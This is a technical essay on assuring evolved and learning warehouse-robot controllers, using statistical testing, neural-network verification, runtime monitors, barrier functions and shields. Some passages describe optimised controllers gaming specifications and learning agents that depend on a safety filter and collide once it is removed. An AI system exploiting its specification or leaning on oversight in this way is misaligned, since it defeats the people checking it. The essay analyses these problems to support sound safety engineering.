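Suppose a person steps out on one trip in 10,000 and the floor is wet on one in 1,000, independently, and the engineer simulates each on half of all trips. Both then happen on a quarter of the simulated trips but only on one real trip in ten million, so such a trip has a weight of

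$$\frac{10^{-4}\times 10^{-3}}{0.5\times 0.5} = 4\times 10^{-7}.$$

If 50 of 1,000 simulated trips end in a collision, all involving a pedestrian and a wet floor, and each collision is given a weight of 4 × 10⁻⁷, the estimated collision rate is 50 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000 = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per trip. At six trips an hour, that is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The 1,000 trips cover 167 hours of driving, whereas seeing 50 collisions in ordinary traffic would require simulating over 400 million hours.

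The result depends heavily on the choice of $q$. If one more trip ended in a collision with a pedestrian on a dry floor, that collision would have a weight of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ and would raise the estimate about twentyfold. A run of 1,000 trips that happened to miss it would give an estimate that is far too low. If $q$ leaves out a dangerous situation, the estimate doesn't include it, however many trips she simulates.

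The engineer also has to know $f$. If the floor is really wet on one trip in 100, her estimate is ten times too low. Salako and Muhammad note that engineers have used importance sampling to test complete self-driving systems, but that such methods typically need validated simulation models, detailed data or fully specified prior probabilities.

### When a search finds nothing

Hudson and Denzinger found no failures in the cautious advisor in ten searches, but it failed when they changed what they were looking for. A search that finds no failures is therefore evidence only about the kind of failure it could have found, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably the search finds such failures.

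Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that her controller has a dangerous fault of that kind. If the search finds 90% of such faults, a clean result lowers the probability to 9%. If it finds only 30%, the probability is still 41%. She can estimate the detection rate by planting known faults in copies of the controller and counting how many the search finds, but she can plant only faults she has thought of. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) calls for firmer statistics on when to stop such tests, how much risk remains and how far to trust the simulator.

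An inaccurate simulator can produce false alarms as well as miss real failures. A search for accidents favours scenarios in which the simulator understates the vehicle's performance, just as selection favours controllers whose performance it overstates. An engineer can often expose a false alarm by repeating the scenario on a real vehicle with a dummy pedestrian. She cannot check for missed failures in the same way, because she has no scenario to repeat.

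The total failure rate is the sum of the failures that the simulator can reproduce and those that it cannot:

$$\lambda = \lambda_{\text{modelled}} + \lambda_{\text{unmodelled}}.$$

Search and importance sampling can help reduce and measure the first term. Without prior evidence about the second term, the engineer must rely on the rule of three and hours on real machines. After a failure-free year with all fifty vehicles, the second term's upper limit is about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, seventy times too high for level e. The fourth premise therefore holds at that level for a controller that nobody can explain, if tests are the only evidence.

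## What can be proved about evolved and multi-agent control

A proof can cover every case, including those no engineer has thought to test. The fifth premise of the argument is that proof does not scale to evolved and interacting controllers.

A proof establishes a stated property of a stated model under stated assumptions. In the warehouse, the property might be that a vehicle stops within 2.6 m, and the model is the formula for stopping distance. The assumptions are that speed never exceeds 2 m/s, the reaction time is at most 0.3 s and the brakes achieve at least 1 m/s². The distance grows with speed and reaction time and shrinks with stronger braking, so it is longest when all three are at their limits, where it is exactly 2.6 m. The proof therefore covers every combination of speed, reaction time and braking within these limits. If dust weakens a vehicle's brakes below 1 m/s², the proof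 is still correct, but it no longer applies to that vehicle.

### Every output of one network

The evolved steering controller is harder to verify because nobody can identify the worst input from its 200 weights. Verification tools therefore calculate with whole sets of inputs. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit.

Take a much smaller network that sets a vehicle's speed $u$ from the distance $d$ to the nearest obstacle ahead. It has two neurons of a common type called ReLU, which pass on a positive input and turn a negative one into zero:

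$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 0.5d), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 0.5d - 2), \qquad u = h_1 - h_2 .$$

The engineer wants to prove that $u$ never exceeds 2.1 m/s at any distance from 3 to 5 m.

1. $0.5d$ lies between 1.5 and 2.5, and so does $h_1$.
2. $0.5d - 2$ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.5.
3. The lowest possible speed is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.0 m/s and the highest 2.5 − 0 = 2.5 m/s.

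This range contains every speed that the network can command, but it extends beyond 2.1 m/s, so it does not prove that the speed never exceeds 2.1 m/s. The true range is 1.5 to 2 m/s. The calculated range is wider because it combines the largest $h_1$, which occurs at 5 m, with the smallest $h_2$, which occurs only at 4 m or less.

She can split the distances into shorter intervals. An interval of width $w$ gives an upper limit of at most $2 + 0.5w$, so ten intervals of 0.2 m complete the proof. She can also keep the neurons' formulas instead of just their limits. Between 4 and 5 m both neurons are active, so $u = 0.5d - (0.5d - 2) = 2$ exactly. The best tools do both, using linear formulas as limits and splitting intervals where those limits are too loose.

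Splitting can take a lot of computation, because each ReLU neuron is either active or inactive, and 30 of them can form up to $2^{30}$ patterns, about a billion. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, note that neural-network verification is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample, but every known method guaranteed to find one or show that none exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

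### How large a network tools can handle

Verification is usually easier than the worst case, as an annual competition shows. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on 3,373 tasks in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94%, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million, so a controller with 200 weights would be among the smallest. The main track also grew to 24 sets of tasks, from the 16 listed the year before in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

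The largest networks make these results look better than they are. Most of them classify images, and a typical property is that tiny changes to one picture don't change the answer, so a proof covers only a very small set of inputs. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN attempted 60,000 such tasks on six image networks, with 1,000 seconds for each, and still ran out of time on 2,994. For one network, it failed to finish 14% of the tasks.

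The tools also make mistakes. The winner gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, gave 94 such answers. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false claim of proof only if another tool produces a counterexample. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a real controller rounds its numbers. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by running two independently written tools, and writing one now takes less work. Researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding assistant. It settled 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors.

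### Adding the machine's motion

A limit on commanded speed doesn't by itself rule out a collision. Reachability analysis computes a region that contains every position the machine can reach. It alternates between calculating all the commands the network might give and calculating all the places those commands could take the machine before the next update.

Suppose the small network drives a vehicle towards a parked pallet 3 to 4 m away. It updates the speed every 0.1 s, and the vehicle reaches each commanded speed at once. Each step then changes the distance to

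$$d' = d - 0.1\,u .$$

At first $u$ is between 1.5 and 2 m/s, so interval arithmetic puts the new distance between 3 − 0.2 = 2.8 m and 4 − 0.15 = 3.85 m. In this range $u$ is $0.5d$, so each step reduces the distance by 5% and the vehicle never touches the pallet. But interval arithmetic discards the link between speed and distance, so its interval widens by 5% per step. After 20 steps, or 2 s, the interval includes zero, and the engineer can't rule out a collision. The true distance is then between 1.08 and 1.43 m.

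More precise tools preserve much of that link. Sasaki and colleagues compared four of them on 12 control problems. In one problem, a car starts 79 to 100 m behind another that suddenly slows down, and a network with five layers of 20 neurons has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, taking 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers only one follower's distance from the car ahead, so it doesn't rule out the growing speed changes that Gunter and colleagues measured along a line of cars.

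Other problems were harder. A small drone had to climb to a target height from anywhere within 0.4 m of its nominal starting point in each direction. CORA proved this in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes and split the starting positions and speeds into 1,024 pieces. JuliaReach succeeded only for a starting range a hundredth as wide. No tool fully solved the spacecraft-docking problem. Simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure kept expanding, much like the interval for the pallet.

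A verification result can depend on how the tool models the network's timing. Three of the tools proved that a network updating its command every 0.05 s moves a pendulum into the required range in time. The fourth, immrax, treated the network as reacting continuously and found a starting point from which the pendulum arrives too late. Both results can be correct because they concern different models.

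Sasaki and colleagues write that none of their networks had more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs. The steering controller has few enough weights, but it might take 100 scanner distances as inputs. To prove that it never hits anyone, the engineer would need a model of what the scanner reports for every arrangement of racks, loads and people, and of how people move. Writing a model she could trust would probably be harder than doing the calculation.

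### A swarm of known size

A fleet can also have too many joint states to check one by one. If each of fifty vehicles can be in one of ten states, the fleet has $10^{50}$ joint states. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about $3 \times 10^{33}$ years to check them all.

If the vehicles are interchangeable, the engineer can record how many are in each state without recording which ones. The number of cases falls to

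$$\binom{59}{9} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{10},$$

which is large but no longer hopeless. This shortcut fails if each vehicle learns its own policy, because exchanging two vehicles then changes what the fleet does next.

Probabilistic model checking explores such states and calculates how likely an event is. The tool PRISM takes a model whose transitions between states carry probabilities, as *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) explains, and can return the probability that a property holds. Suppose a vehicle is waiting near a fire exit. Each minute it moves into the exit zone with probability 0.01, leaves the area for good with probability 0.2, and otherwise stays. The probability $p$ that it ever blocks the exit satisfies

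$$p = 0.01 + 0.79\,p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{0.01}{0.21} \approx 4.8\%.$$

*Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) describes a similar use of PRISM, to check properties such as whether at least two robots enter a zone near a fire exit within a given time. The calculation is exact, but its inputs are estimates. If the vehicle actually moves into the zone with probability 0.05 per minute, the answer rises to 20%.

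The method can be much faster than simulation. *Autonomous Agent Behaviour Modelled in PRISM* (2016) reports a model of one drone collecting three objects, with about 116 million states. PRISM built the model in 8 minutes and checked each property in 5 to 14 minutes, whereas 10,000 simulated runs took over two weeks. But eight vehicles with ten states each have nearly as many combined states, 100 million. The method can be limited to even fewer robots when the model of each one stays close to its real program. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (Schupp, Leofante and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which the method worked only for fewer than four robots.

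These models leave out most of the physics. Schupp and colleagues instead used hybrid automata, which combine separate modes, such as "waiting", with quantities that change continuously within each mode, such as a position or a clock. Whether such a system can reach a given state is undecidable in general, so the tools again calculate enclosures.

In one study, robots had to synchronise their flashes without a leader. Each robot has a clock that runs from 0 to 1. When the clock reaches 1, the robot flashes and the clock restarts. Whenever one robot flashes, the others multiply their clock values by, say, 1.3, and any clock that would reach 1 restarts too. The clocks gradually align, although no rule requires the robots to flash together. A straightforward model of eight robots had 58,728 possible transitions between modes, while a more compact model of the same behaviour had 1,032. After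 further improvements, the researchers proved synchronisation for 280 robots in under four minutes.

That proof assumed exact starting values for all the clocks, so it is closer to one careful simulation than to a guarantee for every start. When each starting value could vary within a hundredth of a cycle, the tool succeeded with two robots but not with three in the 60 seconds allowed. This uncertainty makes the calculation branch. A clock at 0.765 jumps to 0.99 and continues, while one at 0.775 would jump past 1 and therefore restarts. If the clock could be anywhere between these values, the tool has to follow both possibilities, and each may branch again at the next flash.

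### Any number of agents

An owner who adds a vehicle needs to know whether the old proof still holds. The 2018 survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* raises this question for a swarm that gains or loses one robot. It also describes a robot that held the whole swarm in place because its wheels didn't turn but everything else worked normally.

Parameterised verification aims to prove a property for every number of agents at once. It often relies on a cutoff, a group size for which proving the property also proves it for all larger groups. The warehouse crossing has a cutoff if its exits stay clear, because only the front vehicle on each side competes for the space and the vehicles behind make no difference. Checking the 15 combinations of occupied sides is therefore enough for any number of vehicles. Giving way to the right causes a deadlock only when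 all four sides are occupied, while letting the lowest serial number go first works in all 15 cases.

Checking small groups can mislead if no cutoff has been proved. At the packing station, the error shrank with one, two, three or four learning vehicles but grew with five. The engineer can obtain a general proof by changing the design so that each of $n$ vehicles corrects $0.9/n$ of the gap. A tenth of the gap then remains after each shift, whatever $n$ is, but each vehicle has to know $n$.

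Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, developed a technique that establishes cutoffs for a particular class of systems, and tried it on a robotic example. They note that the problem is undecidable in general. Like Rice's theorem, this rules out a method that works for every system, but it still allows proofs for particular systems. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) presents a method that doesn't need a cutoff. According to *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020), an unlimited number of participants can even be easier to handle than a fixed number, as in certain systems with shared memory.

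These methods usually treat agents as copies of a few templates. Fifty vehicles with the same frozen controller fit that description, at least if a simple set of states captures what the controller does. If the vehicles learn their routing tables separately, each one needs its own template.

### Verification as a fitness test

An engineer can verify candidates during an evolutionary search, so that only those that pass survive, instead of checking the winner afterwards. *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020), for example, combines evolutionary search with formal verification for machine control. Genetic programming evolves formulas or programs, which are often easier to analyse than the weights of a neural network.

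Verification time depends on the controller. At 3 seconds per proof, verifying all 40,000 candidates in the warehouse search would take 33 hours. At the 58 minutes that CROWN-Reach needed for the drone, it would take more than four years, so the engineer would have to verify only the most promising candidates. Scoring each candidate only as pass or fail also gives the search little guidance at the start, when nearly every candidate fails. She could instead score each one by the share of starting positions from which the proof succeeds.

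Selection would then favour controllers that are easy to verify, which can make verification much faster. Sasaki and colleagues included two networks for the same navigation task, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained to tolerate whole sets of inputs. CORA verified the first in 412 seconds and the second in 2.3 seconds.

Proof removes one important kind of loophole. The AlphaEvolve candidates that dipped below zero between test points would fail, because a proof covers those gaps. A candidate can still meet the specification without behaving as the engineer intended. Suppose the specification requires that no vehicle touches a person while moving faster than 0.1 m/s. A vehicle that never moves satisfies this. If the engineer adds a delivery deadline, a vehicle that pushes someone against a rack at 0.09 m/s may satisfy both conditions.

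Selection can also exploit the assumptions. If the model includes only people who walk at up to 1.5 m/s, a vehicle that leaves just enough room for them delivers more pallets than one that leaves room for a runner. Selection will therefore favour vehicles with almost no margin beyond what the proof requires. The engineer can add a margin by proving the property for people who move faster than she expects.

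A verifier's errors matter more when a search relies on it to screen candidates. Even if the verifier wrongly accepts only one unsafe candidate in 10,000, a search that tries tens of thousands of unsafe candidates will probably get one through, just as it finds rare loopholes in a score. To catch such errors, the verifier could write out its proof for a small, separate program to check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for their competition.

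The loophole disappears almost completely when the specification covers everything that matters. CryptOpt searches for fast cryptographic code and uses a formally verified checker to prove that the winning program computes the same mathematical function as the original, so the search can change only how the code runs. There is no reference program for driving safely among people, so in the warehouse the problem is largely to get the specification and the model right.

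### The dispute over demanding proof

In autumn 2000, safety engineers on a University of York mailing list argued over whether anyone should demand formal proofs for intelligent systems. Harper's *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications* recounts the debate and takes a side. Ken Frith had started it by writing that the idea of applying formal proofs to such systems did not appeal to him. He asked how anyone could assure a system that changes itself as it learns.

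Peter Ladkin saw no method that came close to formally verifying such a system. He argued that professional codes require engineers to tell a customer when a contract asks for something impossible, but don't oblige them to accept the contract. This strict position protects the public from a manufacturer who accepts weaker evidence only because stronger evidence is unavailable.

Harper replied that proof had set something of a false standard. Formal methods can show that a program matches its specification, but whether the specified behaviour is safe in the world is an empirical question, which engineers answer by trying to refute their theories. His example is an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993. The brakes did not engage at first because the aircraft's weight was not evenly spread across its wheels. Harper thinks the braking logic was right, because braking on unevenly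 loaded wheels could have sent the aircraft off the side of the runway. He attributes the accident mainly to wrong information about the wind.

For systems that had to be built immediately, however, Harper repeated the other engineers' strict advice to remove the AI component, isolate it behind conventional safeguards, or withdraw from the project.

Reachability analysis has weakened part of Harper's case, because it covers the machine's motion as well as its program. He is still right that no calculation can show that the model matches the warehouse. Frith's question also has a partial answer. A proof applies to only one version of a controller, but if it takes three seconds, the manufacturer can repeat it after every update. A new version loses most of its test record. Some tools can also treat the weights as uncertain. If the small network's first weight may drift between 0.45 and 0.55,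 interval arithmetic shows that the speed at 3 to 4 m stays between 1.35 and 2.2 m/s, whatever value the vehicle learns within that range.

The fifth premise is false as a general claim, because engineers have completed proofs for neural controllers with a few hundred neurons, including the modelled motion of the machine. The premise still looks true of the evolved steering controller among pedestrians, and of fifty vehicles that each learn separately. For those, the engineer may do better to prove properties of a simple monitor that can stop the vehicle.

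## Limits enforced while the machine runs

If a monitor always stops the vehicle in time, the steering controller's errors can't hurt anyone in the aisle, even if no engineer can explain or predict those errors. The argument's sixth premise is that such limits leave some hazards uncovered. Whether that premise is true depends on what a monitor can measure, how early it has to act, and whether a safe action is still possible at that point.

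### Overruling the controller

Runtime assurance combines a complex controller that nobody has verified with a simple monitor that engineers can verify. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the general arrangement. In a warehouse vehicle it would repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The steering controller proposes a command, such as "continue at 2 m/s".
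2. The monitor calculates where this command would take the vehicle by the next check, and whether full braking from there would still prevent a collision.
3. If it would, the command goes to the motors unchanged.
4. If it would not, the monitor applies the brakes.
5. The steering controller regains control as soon as its commands are safe again, or only after a further condition, such as a reset by a supervisor.

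Full braking is the fallback in this case, an action the designer has prepared and checked in advance. The monitor must start braking while it can still succeed, which may be well before anything looks wrong.

The US Air Force uses such a monitor on its F-16 fighters. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The monitor calculated that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the controller in this case, and the monitor needed no model of his behaviour.

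Hobbs and colleagues point out that the monitor doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so verifying the monitor gets no harder as the controller grows more complex, and engineers need not repeat the work when the controller changes. This matters greatly for a fleet that keeps learning, because each update invalidates most of a controller's test results but not the evidence for the monitor. They add that a monitor should increase confidence in a system, but that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller.

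Aviation has a standard for this architecture, ASTM F3269, which covers how to bound the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. In the warehouse, the monitor becomes part of the stopping function, so it falls under ISO 13849.

### The safe set

A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but it will. Hobbs and colleagues use this example to separate the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule at this moment, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the machine can keep to the rules forever. For a vehicle at distance $d$ from a parked pallet, the safe set consists of all states with

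$$h = d - \left(v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}\right) \ge 0 .$$

At 2 m/s the vehicle is in the safe set if the pallet is at least 2.6 m away.

An engineer can work out such a formula in advance for a simple machine. For a complicated one, the monitor can simulate the fallback at every check to see whether it ends safely. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but it is less accurate for fallbacks that take longer.

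### A speed cap for the warehouse

The monitor must allow for people moving while the vehicle brakes. Suppose someone walks straight towards the vehicle at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed ISO 13855 uses for positioning protective devices. From 2 m/s, the vehicle needs 2.6 m and 2.3 s to stop, and in that time the person covers 1.6 × 2.3 = 3.68 m. The monitor must therefore react when they are 2.6 + 3.68 = 6.28 m apart.

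If the scanner sees only 5 m, the vehicle may never travel at 2 m/s. With walking speed $w$, the highest safe speed satisfies

$$v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2a} + w\left(t_r + \frac{v}{a}\right) = 5\text{ m},$$

which gives $v \approx 1.66$ m/s. A cap of 1.65 m/s leaves 2 cm to spare. The cap holds for the evolved steering controller, for next month's version of it and for one that has learned something absurd overnight.

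The same formula also sets the speed cap at blind corners, which an evolutionary search would learn to cut. Where a rack limits the view to 3 m, the cap falls to 1.04 m/s. Lower speeds make trips longer, so a 100 m aisle takes about 61 s at 1.65 m/s, compared with 50 s at 2 m/s.

The cap guarantees that the vehicle is standing still when the person reaches it, though the person can still walk into it. The guarantee holds only if the person moves no faster than the assumed walking speed. For someone running at 3 m/s, the cap would have to be 1.07 m/s.

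### The control-barrier condition

With a simple switch, the vehicle drives at full speed until the last safe moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function makes the transition smoother. Let $h(x)$ be a number that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, where $x$ is the state of the machine. The control-barrier condition is

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \gamma h \ge 0, \qquad \gamma > 0 .$$

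The margin $h$ may shrink, but only at a rate of at most $\gamma$ times its current value. Therefore $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\gamma t}$, so a machine that starts inside the safe set stays there.

Suppose the vehicle must stay 0.5 m from a pallet, and ignore its reaction time. With $h = d - 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ per second, its speed may not exceed $0.5h$. That allows 2 m/s at a distance of 4.5 m, 1 m/s at 2.5 m and 0.2 m/s at 0.9 m. To follow this rule, the vehicle must brake at $\gamma v$, which is at most 1 m/s², the most its brakes can deliver. With $\gamma = 1$, it could keep its full speed until it was 2.5 m from the pallet, but would then have to brake at 2 m/s², which it can't. The guarantee holds only if the machine can always obey the condition.

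When the controller issues a command that would break the condition, a filter replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies the condition. The overview *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes the use of such filters in walking robots that must place each foot on a stepping stone, and in car safety systems.

### Sharing the condition between robots

Two robots can share one barrier. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, use

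$$h_{ij} = \lVert p_i - p_j \rVert - (2r + \rho),$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the robots' positions, $r$ is their radius and $\rho$ an extra margin. If every pair starts apart and every joint command satisfies its pair's condition, no two robots ever collide. These conditions are linear in the robots' commands, as *Multi-Robot Collision Avoidance under Uncertainty with Probabilistic Safety Barrier Certificates* (2019) notes, which makes the nearest permitted command quick to find.

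*The Robotarium* (2016) describes an early and demanding use of the method, in a laboratory where outsiders run their own programs on real robots remotely. The operators can't vet every program, so a filter corrects the commands. Ten robots swapped places with the filter on. *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Wang, Ames and Egerstedt, 2016) extended the method to teams that mix cumbersome and agile robots, and tested it on four robots of two types.

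The number of pairs grows faster than the number of machines. Twenty robots form 190 pairs, and fifty vehicles form 1,225. Gadipudi and colleagues measured 16.9 ms for one calculation covering all 20 robots, about a third of the time available between commands. The computer also needs every robot's position and intended command.

The alternative is to give each robot a fixed share of the duty. Suppose two vehicles approach each other head-on with 2 m more than the minimum distance between them. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the gap may close at 1 m/s, so each may drive at 0.5 m/s. If one vehicle is standing still, a central filter would let the other approach at 1 m/s, but a fixed share still limits that vehicle to 0.5 m/s.

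Limits can also contradict one another. A vehicle in an aisle may have to drive at 0.5 m/s or more to keep clear of a robot behind it, and at 0.2 m/s or less because of a robot ahead, so no speed satisfies both limits. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that avoids this conflict. Before each move, it simulates all nearby robots carrying out their commands for one step and then braking to a stop. If two of them would come too close, the filter gradually blends more braking into each command until the simulated stop is safe. Pure braking is always available as a last resort, because the previous check showed that it would be safe from the robots' current state.

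All the robots in an interacting group brake by the same proportion, so one tight encounter can slow the whole group. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 30 robots and ran a trial with five real ones of different kinds, including a car-like robot that cannot reverse. In that trial, the robots kept the required distance with the new filter but came too close with an ordinary barrier filter alone.

Some researchers train a neural network to learn the barrier function. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, trained one with 8 simulated agents and used it with up to 1,024. *GCBF+* (2024) proved that a function of this type can certify a group of any size, which the earlier theory could not do. But the part that engineers are supposed to trust now contains a neural network, so they still have to verify that the learned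 function satisfies the barrier condition, with the tools and difficulties described in the previous section.

### Shields that filter joint actions

For machines that choose among a few separate actions, a shield serves the same purpose as the filter, blocking any action from which a violation could become unavoidable. Suppose two vehicles reach a junction and each can wait or go. The only danger is that both go, so a central shield allows the other three combinations. If each vehicle has its own shield and they can't communicate, neither shield can be sure the other vehicle will wait, so both forbid going and neither vehicle ever crosses.

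*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) starts from an abstract version of this example. Its solution is a contract, a set of guarantees that a computer checks together before the machines run. If vehicle 2 has a shield that always makes it wait, vehicle 1's shield can safely let vehicle 1 go. Earlier methods were more restrictive. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) divides the space into zones, each with its own shield, and keeps a robot where it is if crossing a border might be unsafe. In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), as Adalat and colleagues describe it, a robot may rely only on guarantees from robots that come before it in a fixed order.

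One of their six test environments is a simulated warehouse with two robots, where an empty robot must not block one that carries a requested shelf. Whether it does depends on what both robots do in the same step, so independent shields can enforce this rule only with contracts. In environments where independent shields existed without contracts, robots with contracts earned more reward than those without, and nearly as much as those with a central shield. The search for contracts considered up to 12,001 combinations and certified up to 390 in the largest environments. All the tests ran in simulations with a finite number of states, which a computer can check completely. A real aisle would first have to be simplified into such a model, and the guarantee would then apply to the model.

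### Wrong sensors and worn brakes

Every limit so far depends on the monitor having accurate information about where things are and how well the vehicle brakes. If dust reduces braking from 1 to 0.8 m/s², the speed cap should fall from 1.65 to 1.41 m/s. An engineer can allow for this by assuming weak brakes from the start. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, simulate warehouse robots that can brake at 3.4 m/s², but their safety rule assumes only 1.02 m/s². At 3 m/s, the rule therefore reserves 4.4 m for a stop that needs 1.3 m. The monitor should also ignore any estimate of braking strength that the vehicle learns in service, because such estimates drift.

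Testing the machine's braking is still much easier than checking its controller. A braking test takes a minute and a technician can repeat it every morning, whereas nobody can test a controller with 200 unexplained weights in every situation.

A margin doesn't help if a sensor misses a person altogether or if the monitor is too slow. A vehicle moving at 2 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s get 36 cm closer every tenth of a second. In *Layered Safety* (2026), researchers rolled balls at a four-legged robot at up to 1.5 m/s. A filter that planned ahead failed because it updated its commands too rarely. A fast filter was robust but less efficient. Running the two in series gave the highest success rate.

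A practical shield can fall far short of the theory when hazards move. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports that its shield reduced collisions from 65.62% of episodes to 27.27%. When only recorded contacts are counted, collisions fell from 53.85% to 13.17%. The robots completed 61.38% of their tasks with the shield and 62.93% without it, which is not a significant difference. Even around a stationary hazard, the collision rate was 27.00%. A shield with this record would be a useful addition to other safeguards, but nobody could claim performance level d for it.

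### Machines that do not keep the rule

When two vehicles share the duty to brake, each relies on the other to do so. If they approach head-on, each at 2 m/s, they can wait until they are 5.2 m apart to start braking, because each needs 2.6 m to stop. If one of them is an old forklift with no monitor and keeps coming, it covers 4.6 m during the 2.3 s the other takes to stop. The monitored vehicle would have to start braking at 7.2 m to stop before they meet, and the forklift could still hit it afterwards.

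Designers can treat every unknown machine like the pedestrian, as something that will not give way. That restores the guarantee that the monitored vehicle is at rest on contact, but it requires longer distances and lower speeds. Wang and colleagues reduce the need for this extra caution by having robots observe an unfamiliar neighbour and estimate how it moves. The estimate may fail when it matters, since the brakes of a neighbour that has so far braked gently may later fail. When two machines can both move, no limit on one of them can rule out a collision that the other causes.

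### Monitors that hold one another in place

Suppose two vehicles meet head-on in an aisle too narrow for them to pass. Each controller is commanding forward motion, and the barrier condition reduces both speeds as the gap closes. The vehicles stop at the edge of the safe set and stay there, even though no message was lost and both monitors worked correctly.

Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, show that in such a deadlock the pull towards the robots' goals balances the push from the barrier. The later paper *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) concludes that this happens precisely when safety is about to be violated. Both papers give procedures for getting robots out of deadlock and prove that they work, but Grover and colleagues found that the complexity of the analysis grows roughly exponentially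 with the number of robots.

Rostomyan and colleagues prevent the deadlock in advance. Their robots cross a shared zone, and a central controller lets at most one robot at a time into the part that is dangerous given their stopping distance. A table sets how strongly each robot should give way to each of the others. Rostomyan and colleagues prove that the robots can't all get stuck before any has crossed, provided that one robot has priority over all the rest and every robot's own controller tries to move off from rest. This works for the same reason as letting the lowest serial number go first, but the order can change. In a simulation where the robot with priority broke down 10 m before the centre, the other robot went first.

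The demonstration had only two robots, although the proof covers any number. The proof assumes that robots carry out their commands. If one breaks down inside the zone, the other stops at the edge and would have to wait until someone cleared the way. *A Predictive Cooperative Collision Avoidance for Multi-Robot Systems Using Control Barrier Function* (2025) says that earlier methods that change robots' speeds along fixed paths cannot guarantee that large groups will avoid deadlock. Changing speeds would not help in the narrow aisle, because one vehicle has to reverse.

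### Learning to lean on the monitor

A learning agent can come to depend on a monitor that filters its commands. Suppose the filter turns "drive at the pedestrian at 2 m/s" into "stop". The agent receives the reward for stopping, so it doesn't learn that the dangerous command is bad. The filter also keeps near-collisions out of the agent's experience, so it never learns how to get out of one. When Gadipudi and colleagues trained a standard learner with a filter and then removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes.

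Even if the owner never intends to remove the monitor, it will sometimes fail, and the risk depends on how often the vehicle needs it. The earlier figure of one dangerous event in 10 million hours was for a controller that needed the stopping function once in 100 hours. If the controller learns to rely on the monitor and needs it ten times an hour, the same monitor allows one dangerous event in 10,000 hours.

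Gadipudi and colleagues address this by teaching the agent what the filter would do. Their agent learns only from commands that the robots executed. It also practises on invented near-collisions, for which the filter supplies the right answer, so no robot is put at risk. Robots trained this way, sensing only their surroundings and running without a filter, had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes with up to three robots and four obstacles. Robots trained with a filter and an extra penalty for unsafe commands collided in up to 44% of episodes in the same scenes.

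By the rule of three, 1,800 episodes without a collision show only that collisions happen in fewer than about one in 600 episodes. The result also depended on what the robots could see, and those that received the whole scene instead of their surroundings collided in up to 8.3% of episodes. A policy trained with three robots also ran with twenty without changes, but it stayed free of collisions only with eight or fewer.

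They also prove a bound for robots that can set their speed directly. If the agent never breaks the barrier condition by more than $\nu$, it never goes past the edge of the safe set by more than $\nu/\gamma$, so small errors don't add up over time. With $\gamma = 0.5$ per second and $\nu = 0.05$ m/s, the agent goes at most 10 cm past the edge, and a margin of more than 10 cm absorbs this. The bound requires a limit on the agent's errors in every situation it meets, which is again hard to establish for a neural network. It is probably safest to train the agent this way and leave the monitor on.

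### When stopping is not safe

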